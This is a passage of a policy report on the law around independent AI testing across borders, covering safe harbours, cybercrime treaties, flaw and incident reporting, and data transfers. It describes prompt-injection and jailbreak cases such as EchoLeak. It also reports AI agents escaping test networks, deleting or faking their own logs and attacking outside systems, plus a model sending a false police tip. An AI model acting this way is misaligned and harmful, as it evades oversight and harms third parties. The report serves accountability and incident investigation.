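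Companies work with governments when testing involves the most sensitive weapons information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test its Claude models for nuclear risks. The agency's experts can recognise dangerous answers that an ordinary tester might miss, because they can check them against information they are not allowed to disclose. The agency gave Anthropic general indicators of risk, which the company used to build a filter for worrying conversations. This let Anthropic improve its safeguards without learning the underlying secrets, but outside testers have no equivalent arrangement.

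In general, the worse the material, the more a tester's protection depends on prior authorisation. Someone testing a chatbot for bias can often start work and defend their good faith later. A tester looking for weapons instructions is safer with an invitation from the company, and needs the government's help if the answers may be secret. For abuse imagery, only prior authorisation could protect deliberate testing, and neither country yet offers it in practice.

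The law on abuse imagery is stricter because making the image is already the offence, and a tester cannot undo it by behaving responsibly afterwards. Potential harm alone does not explain the difference, since a working design for a nuclear weapon could kill far more people than any image. Requiring prior authorisation also keeps out offenders who would claim to be researchers, but it means that independent testers cannot check whether a model will produce such images.

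Such images can still appear during a test of something else. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that British testers could commit an offence by accidentally creating one. The safest response is to stop immediately, report the image to the police or an official hotline, and avoid copying it or sending it to anyone else, including the developer. The tester can still tell the developer in writing which model and version produced the image, and when.

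## Does protection in one country hold in another?

Protection in one country usually does not hold in another. A safe harbour changes the law of the country that grants it, so other countries can still treat the same test as a crime. It can give limited help abroad. Countries often refuse to extradite people for something their own law allows, and some prosecute acts committed abroad only if those acts were also crimes where they took place.

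### How one test falls under several laws

The researcher in Lisbon types the prompts in Portugal. The servers that process them may be in Ireland or Virginia, the company has its head office in California, and if the chatbot reveals a stranger's address, that person may live in Seoul. Each of these locations can give a country a reason to apply its own criminal law. AI companies also spread requests across data centres, so testers usually can't tell which countries their prompts were processed in.

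The American hacking law protects any computer used in or affecting commerce between states or with other countries, which includes the computers that run practically every commercial chatbot. In 2001 a federal court in Connecticut applied the law to Aleksey Ivanov, who had broken into a local company's computers from Russia and demanded money. The court held that the crime took effect in Connecticut and that Congress meant the law to reach hackers abroad.

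Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a "significant link" with the country. For unauthorised access, the link exists if either the person or the computer was there. Since 2015, the law has also covered British citizens abroad, but only if what they did was a crime where they did it.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems has similar rules. Each member state must claim jurisdiction if either the offender or the attacked computer was physically in its territory. It must also claim jurisdiction over its own nationals abroad, at least for acts that are crimes where they took place.

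Suppose the researcher in Lisbon is British and the server is in Dublin. Portugal can apply its law because the researcher is there, and Ireland because the server is there. Britain can apply its law only if the test was a crime in Portugal. If the researcher met the conditions of Portugal's exemption, the test would not be a crime there, so Britain could not apply its law, but Ireland still could.

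Because there is little experience with AI, predictions have to rest on the statutes and on cases about other kinds of conduct. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave name a company that has sued a good-faith AI tester in any country, though neither group set out to survey foreign courts.

### The researcher in Lisbon

Portugal's exemption came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). We assume that a Portuguese court would accept the jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and that the researcher meets every condition, including those on reporting and deletion.

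The exemption does not bind an American court, and the US hacking statute has no defence for acts that were lawful in the country where they were committed. The researcher's best protection comes from American law and policy. After *Van Buren*, an ordinary jailbreak is probably not a crime under the statute, and the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research does not depend on the researcher's nationality. Federal charges are therefore unlikely, but state prosecutors do not have to follow the policy.

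If the researcher were charged, Portugal would probably refuse extradition. Extradition normally requires dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries, and the exemption means this test is not punishable in Portugal. The Portuguese constitution also bars extraditing Portuguese citizens to countries such as the United States, except for terrorism and organised international crime. The exemption is only eight months old, so courts have had little chance to confirm how it affects extradition.

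Travelling would be riskier. In July 2001, FBI agents in Las Vegas arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had just spoken at a hacker conference about the security of Adobe's e-books. Sklyarov had helped write software that removed their copying restrictions. Writing it was legal in Russia, but his employer had sold it to Americans. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted the employer, but Sklyarov had spent about three weeks in jail and several months unable to go home. A tester who sells nothing is in a stronger position, but the case shows that legality at home does not prevent an arrest abroad. A third country might arrest the researcher at America's request, depending on its own law.

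Portugal's exemption gives no protection from a civil suit in California over the terms of service, because it removes only criminal liability. EU rules require a company that targets consumers in Portugal to sue them there, but those rules don't bind Californian courts. They also may not cover someone who tests models professionally. An unpaid researcher has a better argument for counting as a consumer, because in 2018 the EU's highest court held that Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, was still a consumer in relation to his private Facebook account even though he lectured and published books about his dispute with the company.

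A Californian court would probably start with the contract. European users may have a contract with an Irish subsidiary, and it may name a European court, so where the case belongs depends on the terms. If the company won in California, it would still need a Portuguese court to recognise the judgment before it could seize anything in Portugal. A lawsuit is unlikely to be worth this trouble unless the test caused a substantial loss.

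Complying with Portuguese law could even strengthen the company's case against the researcher. The law requires the researcher to report the flaw immediately, and the report gives the company a written account of how the researcher broke its terms. A careful researcher would check before testing whether the company has promised not to sue, because it is too late to negotiate once there is a flaw to report.

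Someone in Seoul whose details the chatbot revealed could file a complaint in South Korea. Korea's Criminal Act applies to a foreigner who commits an ordinary offence abroad against a Korean, unless the act was lawful where it took place. Portugal's exemption would therefore probably protect the researcher from Korean charges if the whole test took place outside Korea. If the server was in Korea, prosecutors could treat the offence as committed there, and the exemption would not help.

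The exemption does not protect the colleague who repeats the jailbreaks in Seoul. Korean law forbids people to enter a network without authority or beyond their authority. In 2022 the Korean Supreme Court acquitted people who had copied data from a competitor's hotel-booking app. It held that courts should look for objective signs that the operator had restricted access, such as technical barriers and terms of use. A ban on jailbreaking in the chatbot's terms could therefore count against the colleague. It is unknown whether a Korean court would treat a jailbreak as exceeding authority, or treat the researcher who supplied the prompts as an accomplice. Data protection law determines whether the researcher may send the logs.

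### What the Budapest Convention requires

Two treaties are meant to make countries' hacking laws more alike. The older is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. It had 78 parties by early 2025, but China, India and Russia had not joined (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*). The United States and every EU country except Ireland are parties.

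Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime must make it a crime to access a computer intentionally and "without right". They may narrow the offence, for example by requiring that the person broke through a security measure or had a dishonest intent. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) records that some countries opposed a broad offence because hacking sometimes did no harm or exposed security weaknesses. The optional limits let those countries keep narrower laws.

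The report explains that testing authorised by a system's owner is not a crime under the treaty. There is no such exception for research without the owner's permission, but the phrase "without right", as in the EU directive, leaves national law free to permit it. Portugal can therefore exempt good-faith researchers even if another party declines to. The report is not a binding interpretation, but testers could also cite its statement that merely sending an email or a file to a computer does not count as access. They could argue that the same is true of a prompt, although the argument would be weak if the prompt got an AI agent to open a stranger's files.

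### The dispute over the UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, after a campaign that Russia began. Its text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), defines illegal access in almost the same words as the Budapest Convention, with the same optional limits, and leaves defences to each country's law. It says that people who make or possess hacking tools for authorised testing should not be criminally liable, but it has no equivalent exception for unauthorised research.

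While states were still negotiating the treaty, EFF, an American digital rights group, submitted a letter on behalf of 124 signatories from the security research community. The signatories wanted the treaty to exempt good-faith research explicitly, require malicious intent, and limit the offence to people who bypassed an effective security measure. They feared that the phrase "without right" could turn breaches of terms of service into crimes around the world. They also argued that asking permission first was often impractical, because researchers cannot know in advance which weaknesses they will find.

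Two American technology trade groups, SIIA and CCIA, applied the criticism to AI in *UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2024). They warned that the treaty would discourage red teaming, including tests in different languages and cultural settings, and could hamper the international network of government AI safety institutes.

The drafters addressed security research in explanatory notes in January 2024, months before the trade groups wrote. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that the notes acknowledged ethical hackers who do "authorized penetration testing" and pointed to the words "without right". The notes did not resolve the researchers' main concern, testing without authorisation. The researchers' supporters got the final text to mention the "legitimate activities of security researchers" approvingly, but in an article on preventing crime, and that article does not exempt anyone from prosecution.

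Some criticism of the UN treaty went too far. The Budapest Convention also lacks an exception for good-faith research, although SIIA and CCIA said it did not share the UN treaty's flaws. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo also relay a complaint that the UN article on fraud could cover researchers who deceive people. The final text of that article requires the deception to cause a loss of property and the person to intend a dishonest gain. A tester who pays for an account and pretends to be a nurse neither causes such a loss nor intends such a gain.

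The critics have a stronger argument about who can join. Countries outside the Council of Europe generally must pass a review of their laws and human rights safeguards to join the Budapest Convention, whereas the UN convention is open to every UN member. Leaving defences to national law gives researchers little protection where the government treats them as enemies. Under the UN convention, countries should also use their discretion over prosecutions to make law enforcement as effective as possible. This is in tension with policies of not charging good-faith researchers, though it does not forbid them.

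In their letter, the researchers also warned that several countries could prosecute the same person for the same work. They asked that countries with competing claims consult on which of them should prosecute, as the Budapest Convention already provides. The final UN text calls only for them to coordinate their actions. It requires each country to claim jurisdiction over offences in its territory, and allows each to claim jurisdiction when the victim or the offender is one of its nationals.

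The UN cybersecurity convention requires countries to extradite someone only if the act is punishable in both countries. This is narrower than the "global extradition requirement" that a statement in Scoop's *Canada Must Not Sign Draft UN Cybersecurity Convention* warned researchers would face. Countries may waive the condition that both punish the act if their own law allows, and may also help a foreign investigation into something they do not consider a crime. Portugal could therefore refuse to extradite a researcher for something that is legal there, but still send their logs to foreign prosecutors.

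The convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications and had three by 4 December 2026, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Ninety-six countries have signed, including Portugal and Britain, but the United States has not. South Korea had not signed by July. Countries can sign until 31 December 2026.

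Azerbaijan has used the optional limits and will treat access as a crime only if the person broke a security measure in order to obtain data or had other dishonest or criminal intent. This would help someone who entered a system by accident, but a tester who extracts a chatbot's hidden instructions does intend to obtain data.

### Possible remedies

A treaty exception would give testers the most uniform protection. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 is a precedent from copyright law. It requires countries to let people make accessible copies of books for blind readers, and to let those copies cross borders. A similar protocol on security research could require each party to exempt people who met shared conditions. To help most AI testers, it would need to cover safety flaws as well as security holes.

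The UN convention is an unpromising place to start. States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol to it, and Propp sees the meeting as an opening for Russia to pursue greater control over information. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states have not agreed how civil society groups may take part in the convention's meetings. The EU could act sooner by amending its 2013 directive to require the same exemption in every member state, so that the researcher in Lisbon would also be protected when testing a system on a server in Dublin.

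Under mutual recognition, each country would keep its own safe harbour but accept that a foreign tester who had met the conditions of their home country's safe harbour had not acted "without right". Neither cybercrime convention provides for this. Schengen countries recognise each other's final acquittals so that nobody is tried twice for the same act, but this helps only after a case has begun. The Korean and British rules on acts committed abroad are closer to mutual recognition because they take account of whether the act was lawful where it happened.

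Countries protect testers under different conditions, which makes it hard for one country to recognise another's protection. Belgium, for example, requires officials to agree to publication, and Portugal sets a deadline for deleting data. A country may also hesitate to let another government decide who can probe its computers, since a hostile government could declare its own hackers to be researchers. Recognition is more realistic among countries that trust each other's courts, and they could require testers to report to the authorities in both countries.

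Prosecutors could quickly reduce the risk of a tester being prosecuted in several countries at once, without new legislation. The United States and the Netherlands already have policies on good-faith research, and in 2007 British and American prosecutors agreed to consult early on cases that either country could bring. Prosecutors could extend such an agreement by using the same definition of good faith and letting the tester's home country assess the case first. This would not stop a company from suing, and a new government could withdraw from the agreement.

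A company promise that applies worldwide would help the researcher in Lisbon most, and it needs no agreement between governments. Under both treaties, criminal liability depends on whether the person had a right to access the system, and the owner's permission can give them that right in any country. HackerOne's standard text and GitHub's policy are possible models, although GitHub's refers specifically to American statutes. A better promise would authorise the research under the law of every country, bind the company's subsidiaries, and waive claims in all courts, so that the colleague in Seoul would have the same protection as the researcher.

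Companies can decline to make such a promise or exclude jailbreaks from it, as many do now. The company's home state could limit that choice. If California barred developers from enforcing their terms against good-faith testers, wherever the testers lived, the researcher in Lisbon would have a defence in the court where the company is most likely to sue.

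## What data do testers exchange, and in what form?

AI testing produces evaluation results, which measure how often a model does something, flaw reports, and incident reports. One discovery can lead to all three. If the researcher in Lisbon finds that a chatbot reveals private addresses when asked in Portuguese, the rate at which it does so is an evaluation result, and the message to the company is a flaw report. If a stalker has already used one of the addresses, someone should also file an incident report.

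### Evaluation results

Suppose the researcher tells the colleague in Seoul that a jailbreak works 65% of the time. This could mean that 65 of 100 attempts succeeded, or that the researcher tried each question up to ten times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. By the second measure, a jailbreak that works on only 10% of attempts would score 65%, because the chance of ten independent failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

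The colleague therefore needs to know the number of attempts, the model's exact version, how the researcher accessed it and the date of the test. The record should also list any tools the model could use and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The colleague needs the prompts in the original Portuguese, because a translation may not have the same effect.

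The record must also explain the scoring. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, compared programs that ran the same multiple-choice exam on Meta's LLaMA 65B model. One gave it 64% and another 49%. The programs formatted the questions differently and used different methods to decide which answer the model had chosen. Safety tests leave even more room for disagreement, because the scorer has to judge how harmful each answer was. A tester should share the scoring instructions and some scored answers, and say whether a person or another AI model did the scoring.

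Finally, the record should show how uncertain the result is. Even if the researcher made exactly 100 attempts and 65 succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 74%. A rate of 58% in the colleague's Korean test would therefore not show that the chatbot is safer in Korean.

Several groups have tried to standardise these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, with a three-page template, for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological risks, which helps readers judge whether a company's conclusion follows from its test. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) is a more general questionnaire about who made a test, what it measures, how it works and how reliable it is. *Every Eval Ever* (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) is a common file format that makes results from different testing programs easier to compare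 by computer. Testers could use both STREAM and Every Eval Ever, but no government requires either.

Published results often lack the information that these standards call for. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' own reports on social impacts were sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias had declined over time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

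A complete record can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. This would suit hosted chatbots, because their developers can change a filter overnight without renaming the model. The researcher's 65% might no longer be accurate when the colleague repeats the test a few days later.

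### Flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports. Reporters would identify the system and its version, say when the flaw appeared, describe it, and explain which policy or reasonable expectation it violates. They would also estimate how severe and common the flaw is and say who it could affect.

The evidence entered on the form then depends on the flaw. Someone reporting a security vulnerability would supply a working demonstration, while someone reporting actual harm would say what happened, when, where and to whom. For a flaw that has not yet caused harm, the tester would provide examples, the materials needed to repeat the test and a statistical argument that the examples were not due to chance.

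A tester might find that a chatbot recommends almonds to a user with a nut allergy. One screenshot shows that this can happen, but the developer may dismiss it as a rare mistake. If the tester shows that the chatbot ignored a stated allergy in 30 of 200 recipe requests, and includes those requests, the developer can measure whether a fix works.

The same paper proposes a central body to coordinate disclosure. A tester would send it one report, which it would pass to every affected party. These could include rival developers, companies that build products on their models, and public authorities. Software security has long had such intermediaries, including the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The need may be greater for AI because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

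The central body would hold working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need the trust of competing companies and enough staff to discard false reports written by AI agents. These are good reasons to encrypt dangerous details and give each recipient only what it needs, but they do not justify the present arrangement, in which the finder has to contact every company separately.

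### Why software labels fit badly

Software companies already share flaw reports across borders using CVE identifiers, which are unique numbers assigned to publicly known vulnerabilities. Many also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how easy an attack is and how much it compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

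Some AI flaws fit this system well. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, leak a company's data without anyone clicking anything. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, received a CVE number and a score of 9.3. It fit the system because it affected an identifiable product, could expose confidential data, and was something Microsoft could fix.

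The almond recipe would get a CVSS base score of 0 because the chatbot leaked nothing, changed no files and stayed online. The formula gives 0 when there is no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that gets the chatbot to explain how to build a weapon could also score 0, since the formula measures damage to computer systems and does not count harm that a working system does to people.

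A CVE record usually tells users which versions of a product are vulnerable, but users of a hosted chatbot may not know which version they have and cannot install a fix themselves. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak that works on five companies' models should count as one flaw or five. One CVE identifier would help people see the common weakness, while five would make it easier to track each company's fix.

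It would be sensible to keep these labels for conventional security flaws and give other AI flaws a separate identifier. A single severity score would be less useful for those other flaws than separate estimates of how often they occur, how much skill they take to exploit and how serious the harm could be. A weapons jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts and a biased hiring tool that errs every day need different responses, even if a formula gives them the same score.

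### The OECD framework and the AI Incident Database

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's own working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, separates near misses from incidents. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for reports, seven of them compulsory. The 29 criteria cover the basic facts, the harm, the people and economic sector affected, and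 technical details such as the model, its data and its task. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public reports, such as press coverage, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report. Editors group reports of the same event and name the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system, and the people harmed. The public can check the sources, but the database depends heavily on what journalists and companies choose to publish, so a failure that nobody outside a company has noticed is unlikely to appear.

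The OECD drew on this database when it designed its framework, so the basic facts of an incident should transfer easily between the two. Technical details transfer less well because news stories rarely give a model's version or settings. An authority using the OECD framework could ask the developer for these details, but only seven of the framework's criteria are compulsory, so two countries could both follow it and still collect rather different information.

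The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents seeks to align with the framework "wherever possible". But the guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical triage, and not the separate duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models. An event that the OECD would class as a hazard may also not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. A common framework lets countries describe the same event in the same way, but each country's law still determines whether anyone has to report it.

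### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2028, when all the rules below should be in force, a Californian company tests the hacking skills of a powerful model it already sells in the United States and the EU. On 6 March, an AI agent running on the model escapes its closed test network, enters the computers of a hospital in Lyon, changes some medication records and deletes part of its own log. The company notices on 10 March. On 13 March, the hospital tells the company that a patient received the wrong dose because of one of those changes and became seriously ill.

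California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, 2026; Illinois General Assembly). New York amended its law to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The first category covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the second covers loss of control over a model with the same result. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

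EU rules come from the AI Act and the code of practice, which applies only to companies that signed it. The table reflects both, and the state laws, as they stood in December 2026.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company report the break-in on 10 March? | Only if deleting the log shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
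| Must it report the injury on 13 March? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who must report? | The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
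| How quickly? | 15 days after discovery: 28 March | 72 hours after determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred: 16 March | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it: 16 March | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 5 days for the break-in under the code: 15 March |
| What must the report contain? | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, corrective action, root cause |
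| Must the company send updates? | No | No | No | Under the code, every 4 weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The states react late because their rules mostly apply only after an injury. Between 10 and 13 March, the company knows that an AI agent has changed a hospital's medication records, yet it may not have to tell any of the three states. Each state also requires companies to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But on a strict reading, the event may not count as a critical safety incident until the agent has hurt someone, unless deleting the log makes it one. A sensible company would still warn the hospital immediately.

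According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, California also gives the company 15 days to report, while New York gives it 72 hours. New York's deadline is slightly ambiguous because it runs either from when the company decides that an incident has occurred or from when it had reason to believe so. A company that investigates slowly could try to rely on the later date. Illinois's deadline runs only from when the company had reason to believe an incident had occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

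The EU probably requires an earlier report, but the wording of its law is also uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a serious incident by its effects on health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for complete AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" also seems to cover only physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches, although neither binds the courts.

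OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why this uncertainty matters. It told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the Institute for Law & AI reports that it did not tell the office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suggests that unclear law may partly explain the difference. It wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count as serious incidents, and to clarify when near misses do.

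Other facts would change the EU result. If the break-in had seriously disrupted the hospital's operation as critical infrastructure, the company would have had two days to report under the code, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. If the company had never sold the model in the EU, the duty to report might not have applied. If another company had built the model into high-risk triage software and the software had caused the injury, *Article 73* of the Act would have required the software's provider to report the incident to the national authority in the country where it occurred. The provider would usually have had 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

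### Which parts of the reports match

The company could use the same short description in all four reports, but the date is less simple. The states ask for "the date" of the incident, which could be 6 March, when the agent entered the hospital's system, or the day the patient received the wrong dose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a full timeline among the details the EU code requires. A common form should have separate boxes for when an event began, when it caused harm, when the company noticed and when it told the authorities.

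Recording separate dates for when an incident happened, was detected and was reported would expose delays that the deadlines miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have counted the two months before detection. The Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring California developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

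The company would have to give US states and the European AI Office different reasons why the incident qualifies. It would tell the states that it lost control of a model and someone was injured, and tell the AI Office about a cybersecurity breach and serious harm to health. Even within Illinois, the requirement to disclose internal use is inconsistent, because the state's form must ask about it but the law does not list it among the details a developer has to provide. Internal use is one of the most useful facts in this case, since the agent escaped during an internal test.

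None of the states explicitly asks for the model's name, version or settings, so an official who received two reports might be unable to tell whether the same model had failed twice. The EU's reporting template follows the more detailed code (*European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, recorded by Digital Policy Alert). The company could answer the longer EU questions first and use the answers to complete the state reports, so the differences in content are fairly easy to resolve.

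No reporting form can resolve the conflict between the thresholds. The states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth as many. If the agent in Lyon had run on a model between these levels, the company would probably have had to report to the EU but not to the states. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so the Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reports about all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the present threshold.

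The states provide for mutual recognition only of federal rules. California and New York may let developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. Illinois must designate such documents if they also require independent audits. None of these provisions lets a company submit its EU report instead. The states could add equivalent foreign rules without giving up their own thresholds, as long as the company sent them a copy of the foreign report.

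### The missing evidence

Even a harmonised report would contain only what the company chose to write or could find out. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The company in the Lyon example could send identical, truthful forms to every authority and then let its systems overwrite the records that would show how the agent escaped.

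An investigator would want the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the exact model version, the network's settings and any alerts that staff received. None of the state reporting rules requires a developer to preserve these. California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of information they have published. Illinois also requires large developers to keep audit reports. Neither rule would stop the company from deleting the test network's logs.

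Companies that sign the EU code agree to keep relevant documentation about serious incidents for at least five years and to analyse the root cause in their reports. But the code does not specify which technical logs a company must create. If the hospital's records show that someone entered at 2 a.m. and the company has no record of the agent's activity then, its root cause analysis may be mostly guesswork.

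The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to reconstruct events even when a company cooperates. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, that about 700 of them took part in the attack, and that some agents successfully faked their own transcripts. Investigators therefore could not rely on an agent's log alone and would have needed to compare it with independent records, such as network traffic or the files on Hugging Face's servers.

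Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators needed better access and more time, which a longer incident form would not have given them.

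In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies addressed part of this gap by publishing voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Under these practices, Hoefer reports, companies would preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. The practices also cover near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the company, so they would apply to an agent that escaped its test network but never reached the hospital.

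The guidance separates such "control incidents" from attacks in which someone deliberately makes a model misbehave. The distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but it means that most jailbreaks by independent testers belong in a flaw report. The practices are voluntary, so companies can legally ignore them, and those with the worst records may have the strongest reason to do so.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The state would also be able to demand records and testimony, direct a company to investigate particular questions and bring in outside experts. The reporting law does not currently let California's emergency office require even a follow-up report. The proposed powers would do more for public safety than another mandatory field on the reporting form, because officials could check whether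 a company's account was true.

Companies may resist keeping such detailed records. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when staff knew, could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. The EU has tried to reduce this fear by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like the one in aviation that protects companies from sanctions for incidents they report. Such a safe harbour should protect the act of reporting but keep companies liable for the harm itself, so that a company that injures a patient can't escape responsibility by reporting it on time.

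## Which laws stop test data from crossing borders?

A more complete test record is more likely to contain information the law protects. The EU restricts exports of personal data to protect the people concerned, while the United States and China also restrict exports that could help a rival government. These rules were not written with AI testing in mind, but they affect who can receive test logs. A researcher in Lisbon can probably send logs to Seoul with little formality. Most colleagues in Boston would have to sign a contract first, and a colleague in Beijing should probably not receive the personal data at all.

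### What a test record can contain

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and testers can sometimes get them to repeat it, so test logs can contain strangers' personal data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites work that partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

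Chatbots also invent details. A false medical history attached to a real person's name is still personal data under EU law, but an address for someone who does not exist is not. The researcher in Lisbon may be unable to tell the two apart without looking people up, which means handling more of their data, so it is safer to treat every plausible detail as real.

Testers who work with a company may see much more, such as real users' conversations, which the company might share so they can measure how often its model gives dangerous advice. Charnock and colleagues warn that internal messaging channels can mix safety discussions with unrelated personal information. Test sets can be sensitive too, since checking whether a medical chatbot works equally well for everyone may require patients' records, and checking a face recognition system requires images of faces.

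Copyright and trade secret law can also restrict the transfer of test data. If a model reproduces several pages of a novel, the test log contains a copy of them, and the copyright exception that lets a researcher keep that copy in Portugal may not exist in the recipient's country. Testers can usually share trade secrets only as far as their contract with the company allows.

### How the EU controls exports

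The researcher works in Portugal, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to them wherever the people in the logs live. Sending a Seoul resident's address back to Seoul is therefore subject to the same rules as any other export.

The easiest legal basis for exporting personal data from the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. Data can then go there almost as freely as to another member state. South Korea has had an adequacy decision since December 2021, and in September 2025 its regulator recognised the EU's protection in return. The two decisions are a working example of the mutual recognition that safe harbours for testers lack.

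Where there is no adequacy decision, the sender and recipient can sign standard contractual clauses that the Commission has approved. The recipient's promises include keeping the data secure and telling the sender if a government demands it. Because the contract does not bind the recipient's government, the sender must also assess whether local law would let officials override these promises. If it would, the sender must add protection such as encryption or not send the data.

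The GDPR also has exceptions. One allows an export if the people concerned explicitly consent, but the researcher would have to find and persuade everyone whose data is in the logs. Another allows a small, one-off export for a compelling reason, but the sender must tell the regulator and the people concerned. Serious breaches of the transfer rules can lead to fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

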